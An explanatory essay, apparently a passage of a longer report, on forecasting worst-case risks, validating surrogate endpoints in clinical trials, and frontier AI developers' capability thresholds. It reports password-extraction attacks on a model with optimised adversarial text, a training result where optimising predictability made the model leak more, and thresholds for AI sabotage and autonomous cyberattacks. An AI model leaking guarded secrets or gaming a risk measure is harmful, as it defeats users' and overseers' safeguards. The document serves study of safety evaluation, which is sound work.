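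A sample of 30% was still enough to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. This was a fairly easy test, because the 25 rewordings of each question were split at random, so almost every question would have had versions in both groups. Real users will also ask questions that no tester thought of.

### When severe events have a different cause

Extrapolating the tail of a distribution assumes that the worst events are more extreme versions of the mild ones. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explicitly treats collisions as the most extreme conflicts on a single scale. That is plausible for alert drivers who brake a little late, but a driver who falls asleep doesn't brake at all, and may have driven through the same junction for months without a conflict before hitting someone at full speed. If sleeping drivers cause half the crashes, a forecast based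 on late braking will miss about half of all crashes, however well the curve fits the observed conflicts.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts into several parts. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. But if the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query that users will send, the forecast tends to be too low, perhaps far too low.

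They demonstrated this with a model told to keep a password secret. Most of the queries were moderately clever attempts to extract it, but 0.32% contained text that a computer had optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 queries has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The problem also occurred with toxic messages from real users, which they used to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

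Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate, which puts optimisation pressure on the forecast itself. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, training made the model more predictable by making it more dangerous. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, both the error and the risk fell, but Schwarzer and Niekum still recommend checking trained models with measurements that the training never used.

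Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. An attacker who finds a query that works can share it with thousands of others, which would make a one in 100,000 query common. Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

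An analyst can check for a curved tail by hiding the most extreme tenth of the data and trying to forecast it from the rest. This check can't reveal a cause that is missing from the data altogether. To find missing causes, someone has to examine past disasters and known types of attack, and check whether the sample includes milder versions of each. Any that have no milder versions in the sample need their own estimate. The depot company could fit a curve to the sizes of its leaks, but it would need a separate event tree for lightning.

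## Testing a surrogate endpoint against the true outcome

The depot company will probably never see enough serious fires to check its leak count against them. Medical researchers can often make this kind of check, because heart attacks and cancer deaths are common and a large trial eventually records hundreds of them. Statisticians can then test whether the early measurement would have led to the right conclusion about the treatment.

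### Prentice's definition

In the 1980s, researchers often used "surrogate" for any convenient measurement that correlated with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test for any treatment effect on it is also a valid test for any treatment effect on the true outcome. If the true outcome is survival, for example, a drug should change survival if and only if it changes the surrogate. Prentice considered having the definition also cover the size of the effect, but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

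An endpoint can also meet the definition for some treatments but not others. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart attacks without changing blood pressure.

To make the definition testable, let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The expression f(T | Z) means the distribution of outcomes among patients on a given treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

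1. The treatment affects the true outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth condition, that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome, is the most important. Suppose two patients have the same cholesterol level, but only one takes a drug to lower it. If cholesterol meets the condition, they should have the same risk of a heart attack. The count of extra heartbeats failed this condition in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, because the drugs killed patients in a way that the count did not reflect.

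The reason it matters is visible in the formula for the outcome on each treatment, which is an average over all the surrogate values that patients might have:

f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

If the fourth condition holds, the first term inside the integral is the same for every treatment. If the treatment also doesn't change the surrogate, the second term is the same too, so the outcome can't depend on the treatment, as the definition requires.

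A treatment can change a surrogate without changing how often the true outcome occurs, even when the surrogate fully determines the risk. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three levels, at which the risk of a bad outcome is 20%, 50% and 80%. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the middle level, 100 to the best level and 100 to the worst. The changes in risk cancel out, so 56% of patients in each group have the bad outcome.

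Prentice applied the fourth condition to breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. To meet the condition, their definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and unscreened women.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group had better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits than the control group, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Prentice suggested that improving a risk factor may take a long time to produce a benefit, and may never fully make up for the earlier years of higher risk.

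### Why the fourth criterion is nearly impossible to prove

Researchers can establish the first three conditions by finding a statistically significant effect. The fourth requires showing no effect, and a failure to find one may only mean that the trial was too small.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrated this with a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful. After a year, 54% of the patients taking it had lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo, and the percentages who had lost two lines at six months were almost the same. The surrogate also strongly predicted the true outcome. Of the patients who had lost two lines at six months, 80% had lost three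 after a year, compared with 17% of the others.

The first three conditions were met. Testing the fourth meant comparing patients who had the same result at six months. Among them, the odds of losing three lines were still 1.44 times as high on interferon, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). The lack of significance does not mean that the surrogate passed, because 1.44 is not close to "no effect" and the trial could not show whether the remaining effect was real.

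This means researchers can show convincingly that a surrogate fails the fourth criterion, but not that it passes. The less data they have, the less likely they are to detect a failure.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of asking whether it accounts for all of it. Let β be the treatment's effect on the true outcome, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

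PE = 1 − β_S / β

One way to test a surrogate is to measure how much of a treatment's effect on the true outcome disappears after adjusting for the surrogate. A trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years. The drug's effect on heart attacks and deaths from heart disease was −0.261 on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year reduced the effect to −0.131, so cholesterol explained an estimated 50% of it, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%.

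The formula can give 591% because it is a ratio of two effects, not a true proportion, so it can fall below 0 or above 1. In the invented cases below, the effect through the surrogate and the effect by other routes always add up to a total effect of −0.2 (a benefit).

| Effect through the surrogate | Effect by other routes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
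| −0.3 | +0.1 | 1.5 |
| +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The third and fourth rows describe plausible cases. In the third, the drug has a harmful side effect that cancels part of the benefit. In the fourth, it makes the surrogate worse but helps patients in some other way.

Random error can also push the estimate out of range, especially when β is close to zero, because dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce extreme values. Freedman and colleagues calculated how large β must be, relative to its standard error, for the estimate to be useful. Suppose the surrogate explains the entire treatment effect. If the effect is twice its standard error, which is just enough for significance, researchers have at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of it. At four times the standard error, the chance is about 92%. Even at eight times, the chance of showing that the surrogate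 explains more than three-quarters of the effect is only about 73%.

Buyse and Molenberghs pointed out that such large effects are rare, and that if researchers could measure a treatment's effect on the true outcome so precisely, they wouldn't need a surrogate.

### Perfect correlation and the wrong answer

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion explained with two quantities. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is how closely the surrogate and the true outcome agree in individual patients, after allowing for treatment. In the interferon trial, the relative effect was 0.94, but the confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association was much clearer, with an odds ratio of 18.5 and an interval from 8.9 to 38.8.

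One trial can measure the second quantity, the adjusted association, fairly well because every patient provides evidence about it, but the whole trial provides only one comparison for estimating the first. Researchers may therefore be tempted to rely on the adjusted association, which is usually both strong and precise.

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome and still mislead about a treatment's effect. In a hypothetical trial, each patient on placebo has a disability score of twice their blood marker level, and each patient on the drug has a score of four times theirs. The correlation is perfect in both groups. The drug lowers the average marker level from 10 to 6, which looks like a 40% improvement, but the average disability score rises from 20 to 24.

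This can happen when a surrogate lumps together dangerous and harmless cases. Two trials found that aspirin reduced the number of people with adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Even if every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, aspirin might mainly prevent the ones that would never have become cancer. In a trial of finasteride, fewer men on the drug than on placebo developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were of the high-grade kind that is more likely to kill. Counting cancers alone would have made the drug look better than the evidence justified. (The count of high-grade cancers didn't show that deaths would rise, either. For that, someone has to count deaths.)

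A correlation among patients, however strong, therefore can't show that changing the surrogate changes the harm. That takes evidence from many treatments.

### Looking across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) extended the approach from one trial to many in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*.

1. Collect randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, ideally with the records of every patient.
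2. Measure the individual-level association, which is how well a patient's surrogate predicts the same patient's true outcome.
3. For each trial i, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_i, and its effect on the true outcome, β_i.
4. Plot one point per trial and fit a line, β_i = λ₀ + λ₁α_i + error.
5. Calculate the trial-level R², the share of the variation in the effects on the true outcome that the line explains.
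6. Use the line to predict the effect on the true outcome in a new trial that has measured only the surrogate, with a margin for error.

The slope, λ₁, is the expected change in a treatment's effect on the true outcome for each unit change in its effect on the surrogate. The intercept, λ₀, is the expected effect on the true outcome of a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate, so it should be zero. If it isn't, treatments are probably also affecting the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a surrogate as perfect when the intercept is zero, the slope is nonzero, and every trial lies exactly on the line.

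Fitting the line is difficult because α_i and β_i are estimates whose errors tend to be correlated. If the treatment group in one trial happens to contain healthier patients, the treatment will look good on both measures. Enough chance imbalances like this can make the estimates fall along a line even if the true effects are unrelated. The analysis therefore has to allow for the errors in both estimates and for the correlation between those errors.

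### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed the surrogate threshold effect as a more practical measure than R². It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit on the true outcome, after allowing for the uncertainty of the prediction.

Cancer trials usually report effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means patients on the new treatment die at 80% of the comparison group's rate. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is zero when there is no effect and negative when the treatment helps.

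Suppose that past trials give an intercept of zero, a slope of 0.8 and a prediction margin of 0.16 either way. The margin would normally vary with the size of the effect, but a constant one keeps the arithmetic simple. If x is the log hazard ratio for relapse, the least favourable plausible log hazard ratio for death is 0.8x + 0.16. For this to be below zero,

0.8x + 0.16 < 0, so x < −0.20

Since e^−0.20 is 0.82, the model predicts that a new drug extends life only if it cuts the relapse rate by at least 18%.

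| Hazard ratio for relapse | Predicted hazard ratio for death | Plausible range | Predicts a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 1.08 | No |
| 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 to 1.00 | Borderline |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.88 | Yes |

The first drug might well extend life, but its effect on the surrogate isn't enough to show that it does. If the results of past trials were more scattered and the margin were 0.40, the threshold would be a hazard ratio of 0.61, and even the third drug would not meet it.

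A decision-maker can also require a benefit of a minimum size. With the original margin, the hazard ratio for relapse must be 0.72 or lower to predict at least a 10% reduction in the death rate. All these thresholds assume that the new trial has measured its effect on relapse exactly. If the trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.87, the true effect may be too weak to meet the 0.82 threshold, so a cautious reader would want the whole interval below 0.82.

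Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses new drugs, uses both measures. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, it accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is above 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) and the underlying studies are reliable. It draws no conclusion from the surrogate if the upper limit is below 0.7. For results in between, it uses the surrogate threshold effect. This standard is demanding enough that the time until relapse or death in HER2-positive breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85, falls in the middle group because the lower limit is 0.67.

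A fixed cut-off for R² has a weakness because R² depends on how much the treatment effects varied across trials. In the example, a margin of 0.16 implies that trials typically miss the line by about 0.08. If the effects on survival have a standard deviation of 0.2 across trials, R² is 0.84. If all the treatments were about equally good and the standard deviation is only 0.1, R² is 0.36, even though the predictions are just as precise. A technical document for Britain's health technology assessor, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), argues that cut-offs may be unnecessary and that the focus should be on the predictions and their uncertainty. That seems the better approach for anyone deciding about a particular drug.

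### A success in colon cancer

Disease-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer returns or the patient dies. In their 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues list it as a successful surrogate endpoint in patients who have had surgery for early colon cancer, citing an analysis of 18 trials with 20,898 patients.

*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) graded 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. Disease-free survival was the only surrogate with consistently strong evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. In cancer that had already spread, the median R² was 0.55 for the time until the disease got worse and 0.33 for tumour shrinkage.

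One plausible reason for the difference is that more can happen between the surrogate and death in advanced disease. After successful surgery, most patients who die of colon cancer relapse first, so a treatment that prevents relapses removes the main cause of those deaths. In advanced disease, a drug that delays growth by two months leaves the cancer in place, and later treatments may affect survival more than that delay does.

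### A failure in prostate cancer

*Meta-Analysis of Candidate Surrogate End Points in Advanced Prostate Cancer*, by Gharzai, Jiang and colleagues, tested five candidate surrogates for survival using 143 randomised trials with 75,601 patients. None had a trial-level R² above 0.70, the threshold the study required.

| Candidate surrogate | R² | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical failure (signs of progression in a blood test) | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
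| Time to biochemical failure or death | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Clinical failure | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.56 |
| Time to progression or death | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Time to progression on scans or death | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.63 |

The two surrogates at the bottom of the table each explained half of the variation in survival effects, in trials with more than 52,000 patients. None of the main candidates was consistently the best across types of treatment, or across cancers that did and didn't respond to hormone treatment.

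Gharzai and colleagues used published summaries instead of patient records, and described their method as a screening tool. Random error in each trial's estimates can distort R², and the interval for one candidate extends just above 0.70. The result is good evidence against treating these measures as validated, but it doesn't show that they are useless. It also applies only to advanced disease. In prostate cancer that hasn't spread, the time until the cancer spreads or the patient dies has been validated as a surrogate.

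Testing a surrogate against the true outcome takes many trials. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study of cancer screening, found that trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on a surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting an effect on deaths. So even when a surrogate is valid, some trials will find a significant effect on the surrogate and none on deaths. A large British trial of ovarian cancer screening found fewer late-stage cancers but no fall in deaths, and critics were wrong to conclude from this that the surrogate is invalid. The heart-rhythm trial was different because deaths more than doubled.

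### What happens in practice

Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug need to know how much it helps, and surrogates can mislead them. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals, in which 62% of the trials that used surrogates reported a positive effect, compared with 37% of those that used outcomes patients care about. The surrogate trials also reported effects that were 28 to 48% larger on average. This gap is a reason to insist on an estimated slope instead of assuming that a 30% improvement in the surrogate means 30% fewer deaths. It isn't a direct measure of exaggeration, because many of the trials tested different treatments.

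Regulators have often accepted surrogates without this kind of evidence. Weir and Taylor describe a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the FDA based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. The review found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of them, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%.

In 2026 a task force from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published guidance on the problem. Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, sort the evidence into three levels. The weakest is biological plausibility, which is necessary but not enough. The next is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients, and the strongest is an association between treatment effects across trials. Their main recommendations are to:

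- state which outcome the surrogate replaces, for which patients and which treatment;
- find the relevant trials by a systematic search, so that nobody can pick the favourable ones;
- estimate both the individual-level and the trial-level association, preferably from patient records;
- use methods that allow for error in both treatment effects and for the correlation between those errors;
- carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate of the drug's value, and find out how weak the surrogate's link to the outcome would have to be to change the decision;
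- consider paying for the drug provisionally while trials collect more data.

Bujkiewicz and colleagues warn that predictions from individual-level evidence are especially vulnerable to the surrogate paradox. They also found that few appraisals had used trial-level evidence in their economic models, even though suitable methods exist. Manufacturers often say they lack the data.

That is a fair excuse for a rare disease with two small trials. It is less convincing when dozens of trials have measured both outcomes but the companies that ran them haven't shared the patient records. The task force argues that sharing patient records from every randomised trial is an ethical duty, and it wants an independent body to maintain a public collection of good validation studies.

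### Transfer to a new kind of drug

After a surrogate has passed all these tests for one class of drugs, the maker of a new drug that works differently may want to rely on the same surrogate.

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and deaths. Combined hormone therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, but a large randomised trial found that it increased heart disease, a harm that no amount of data on statins could have revealed. Baker and Kramer suggest that the hormones caused this harm through another mechanism, perhaps by making blood more likely to clot in the arteries of the heart.

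Statistical methods can't establish whether a surrogate will hold in a new trial either, because they assume that the new trial is comparable to the earlier ones. Stijven and Gilbert (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*. The trials analysed have to be like random draws from a larger population of trials, and the result applies only to new trials from that population. They tested antibody levels as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19, and their population was all the late-stage vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. They caution that such a result doesn't in principle extend to vaccines with very different mechanisms. Someone has to judge from biology whether the next trial belongs to the population, because the data can't show this.

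In the worked example, a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70 for relapse passed the threshold of 0.82, and the model predicted a 25% lower death rate. Suppose the drug has a new side effect that raises the death rate by 15% but can't be detected from the relapse data. That adds 0.14 to every predicted log hazard ratio. The expected reduction in the death rate falls to about 13%, and the threshold moves from 0.82 to 0.69, so the drug no longer passes.

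A surrogate can also lose its value when the drug stays the same but the care around it improves. Buyse and colleagues compare two analyses of advanced colorectal cancer. When the only treatments available after progression were based on one old chemotherapy drug, the time to progression or death had an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, with more treatments available, it was 0.46. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Patients whose cancer progressed early could now receive another treatment that kept them alive.

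Agencies including NICE advise against generalising a surrogate to other treatments or populations. Following this advice strictly would rule out surrogates for the first drug of a new kind, so Bujkiewicz and colleagues discuss some compromises. One is a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome for each class of drugs, but pulls these estimates closer together the more similar the classes seem. It needs a fairly large number of trials from at least three classes. Another is to ask experts how far the new drug might depart from the old relationship, and to widen the prediction accordingly. They suggest this for nivolumab, an immunotherapy whose appraisal used a surrogate relationship from trials of interferon. Both approaches reflect the uncertainty better than using the old relationship unchanged, though the second relies on opinion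 in place of missing data.

The best evidence that a surrogate will work for a new class of drugs is that it has worked for earlier classes. Several classes of drugs that lower blood pressure have also prevented strokes, so the next class has a good chance of preventing them too. An analyst can test a surrogate's record by leaving out one class at a time, using the rest to fit a line relating the surrogate to the true outcome, and checking whether the line predicts the results for the missing class. If it fails for one of the old classes, analysts have little reason to trust it for a new one. Even if it succeeds for all of them, a new drug could have a side effect that none of the others had, which is why accelerated approval requires further evidence after a drug reaches the market.

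## Writing capability thresholds for AI models

Cancer researchers can check a surrogate against thousands of recorded deaths. AI developers have no such record for the catastrophes they fear most, so they work backwards from the harm to an ability they can test for:

feared harm → threat scenario → missing ingredient → capability threshold → test → safeguard

A threat scenario describes who might cause the harm and how. A model crosses the threshold when it could supply what those people currently lack to carry it out.

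Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an example of a capability threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fears that someone will create a new chemical or biological weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. In its scenario, the attackers are a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs but no expert, because only a few hundred people in the world have the necessary knowledge. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of those people.

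"Otherwise" here means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The fixed date matters because small increases add up. If each new model raises the team's chance of success by 4 percentage points over the previous one, none of them looks dangerous compared with its predecessor, but five of them raise the chance by 20 points.

The scenario also determines which safeguards make sense. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known types of weapon. The main danger is that many users could get around the model's restrictions, so Anthropic screens conversations automatically, exempts only trusted users, and pays outsiders who find weaknesses. In 2025 it stopped requiring the security standard for this threshold to cover sophisticated insiders, because the few employees who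 could steal the model add little to this risk.

Developers can also set thresholds on things other than capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body for AI developers, describes three alternatives:

- A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training.
- A risk threshold is a number, such as the highest acceptable probability of a given loss.
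- An outcome-based threshold describes an intolerable result and how a malicious user might bring it about with AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as a compromise. They are less direct than risk thresholds but easier to measure, and they track risk better than compute does. The brief warns that they can miss how people will use a system after its release.

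### From training compute to measured uplift

A developer can look for signs of danger at several points between the start of training and an attack. The table starts with the indicator furthest from the harm.

| Indicator | When a developer can have it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | How efficiently the developer uses the compute |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Abilities that come from later stages of training |
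| Benchmark score | Once the model can attempt tasks | How the model copes with real targets |
| Expert-led assessment | After days or weeks of work | What less skilled people could do with the model |
| Measured uplift | After a trial with human participants | Whether anyone wants to cause harm, and the target's defences |

Compute is the earliest indicator available, and developers can measure it consistently. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* treats it as a stopgap until better measures mature, and suggests using it as one of several triggers for testing a model directly. However, a compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Anthropic illustrates a year of progress with three times the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient. If algorithms improved at that rate, a developer could match today's model in two years with one-ninth of the compute, and a threshold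 set at today's level would miss the new model.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, the loss over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of 20% would have a loss of 1.61. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

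In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published losses for OpenAI's models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

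Such a threshold gives less warning when the loss is falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take about three years at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one.

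Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but raised two problems. The first is that loss covers only pretraining. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all its progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length. A threshold based on loss alone would have rated the two models as about equally dangerous, a serious failure for a safety indicator.

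The second problem is that the loss depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into pieces, so a loss of 0.75 at one company may not mean the same at another. Developers could remove part of this difference by measuring loss per character on a shared text that none of them had used for training. OpenAI admits that the sample behind its own trend is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the trend's sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

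Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So although a loss of 0.70 may be a good reason to start testing for dangerous abilities, a developer can't tell from the loss which ones the model has.

Benchmarks, expert-led assessments and uplift trials test those abilities more directly. Benchmarks are the easiest to repeat. Experts can set the model realistic problems and change their approach when it gets stuck, but two groups of experts may reach different conclusions. Uplift trials are the closest proxy for the harm because they measure what people achieve with the model, but they are the slowest.

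### Three policies on one risk

The table compares the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | One for helping people with basic training to make known weapons, and one for replacing scarce experts in making new ones | Two levels of capability, High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection |
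| Capability or outcome? | A capability, but only for weapons that could cause a catastrophe | A capability | A capability, defined by the risk it creates |
| What crossing triggers | For known weapons, at least the protections Anthropic already has. For new ones, equally strong protections across more uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting threats | At High, no release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At Critical, safeguards during development as well | A set approach to reducing the risk, and a recommended level of security |

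All three companies therefore base the threshold on what a model can do. Anthropic refers to the outcome when it describes adequate safeguards. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses the lower threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI differs in having a Critical level that applies even to a model it never plans to release. This makes sense because someone could steal such a model, or it could cause damage by itself during testing. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

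The policies are hard to compare because they depend on words such as "significantly", "sufficiently" and "heightened", which each company interprets for itself. They also cover different risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks of misuse, but Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for either. Its other two thresholds cover models that could carry out sabotage and models that could automate research. A model whose only dangerous skill was hacking could therefore reach OpenAI's highest level without clearly crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

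A public government standard would give outsiders something to compare the policies with. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government has not published its framework for the most advanced models.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with a specific list of controls. The policy also called for tests with a safety margin, so that a passing model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped this margin in October 2024 because nobody could yet reliably predict what a larger model would be able to do. The company also stopped naming in advance the tests that would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to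 approve each one beforehand.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also replaced the lists of controls for future models with a general requirement that developers make a strong argument for safety.

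Anthropic justifies the first change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a real problem, but every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic has partly addressed this with conditional promises, such as delaying development if necessary when it has a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether such a condition holds.

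The second change extends the argument from 2024. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had to clarify or revise the definition of its own automated research threshold twice within five months of the rewrite, which supports this claim.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also counts, which roughly means twice as much progress in a year as Anthropic would otherwise expect, probably because of automation. The February wording left it unclear whether the doubling referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have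 slowed to a quarter of its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then four times as fast as it would have been without the tools, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall trend might continue without accelerating.

It would have been hard to write a good test in 2023 for something that Anthropic was still defining in 2026. With a fixed test, people are also tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety long after the test has stopped being informative.

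The objection is that a company that chooses its evidence after seeing the model can favour evidence that lets it proceed. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, noting that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic (2026) also wrote in February that it had become harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic said it prefers capability tests to loss as a measure, but "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric".

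Outside review could make after-the-fact choices more trustworthy. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and wants independent experts to comment publicly on it. But it requires a full external review only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that crosses the research threshold, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Otherwise, the chief executive and another company official decide whether the assessment is good enough. They also need approval from the board and the trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

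Anthropic could meet much of the objection by naming a few tests in advance that would always trigger a fuller assessment. It could still add other tests, and it would not have to go back to fixed tests for the final decision. Its 2024 policy included something similar for models that can act autonomously. A model that reached a "checkpoint" would get more testing while Anthropic prepared stronger safeguards, but it would not automatically need those safeguards.

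### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cyberattacks to Astra, a model it was still developing. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

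On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert opinion. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

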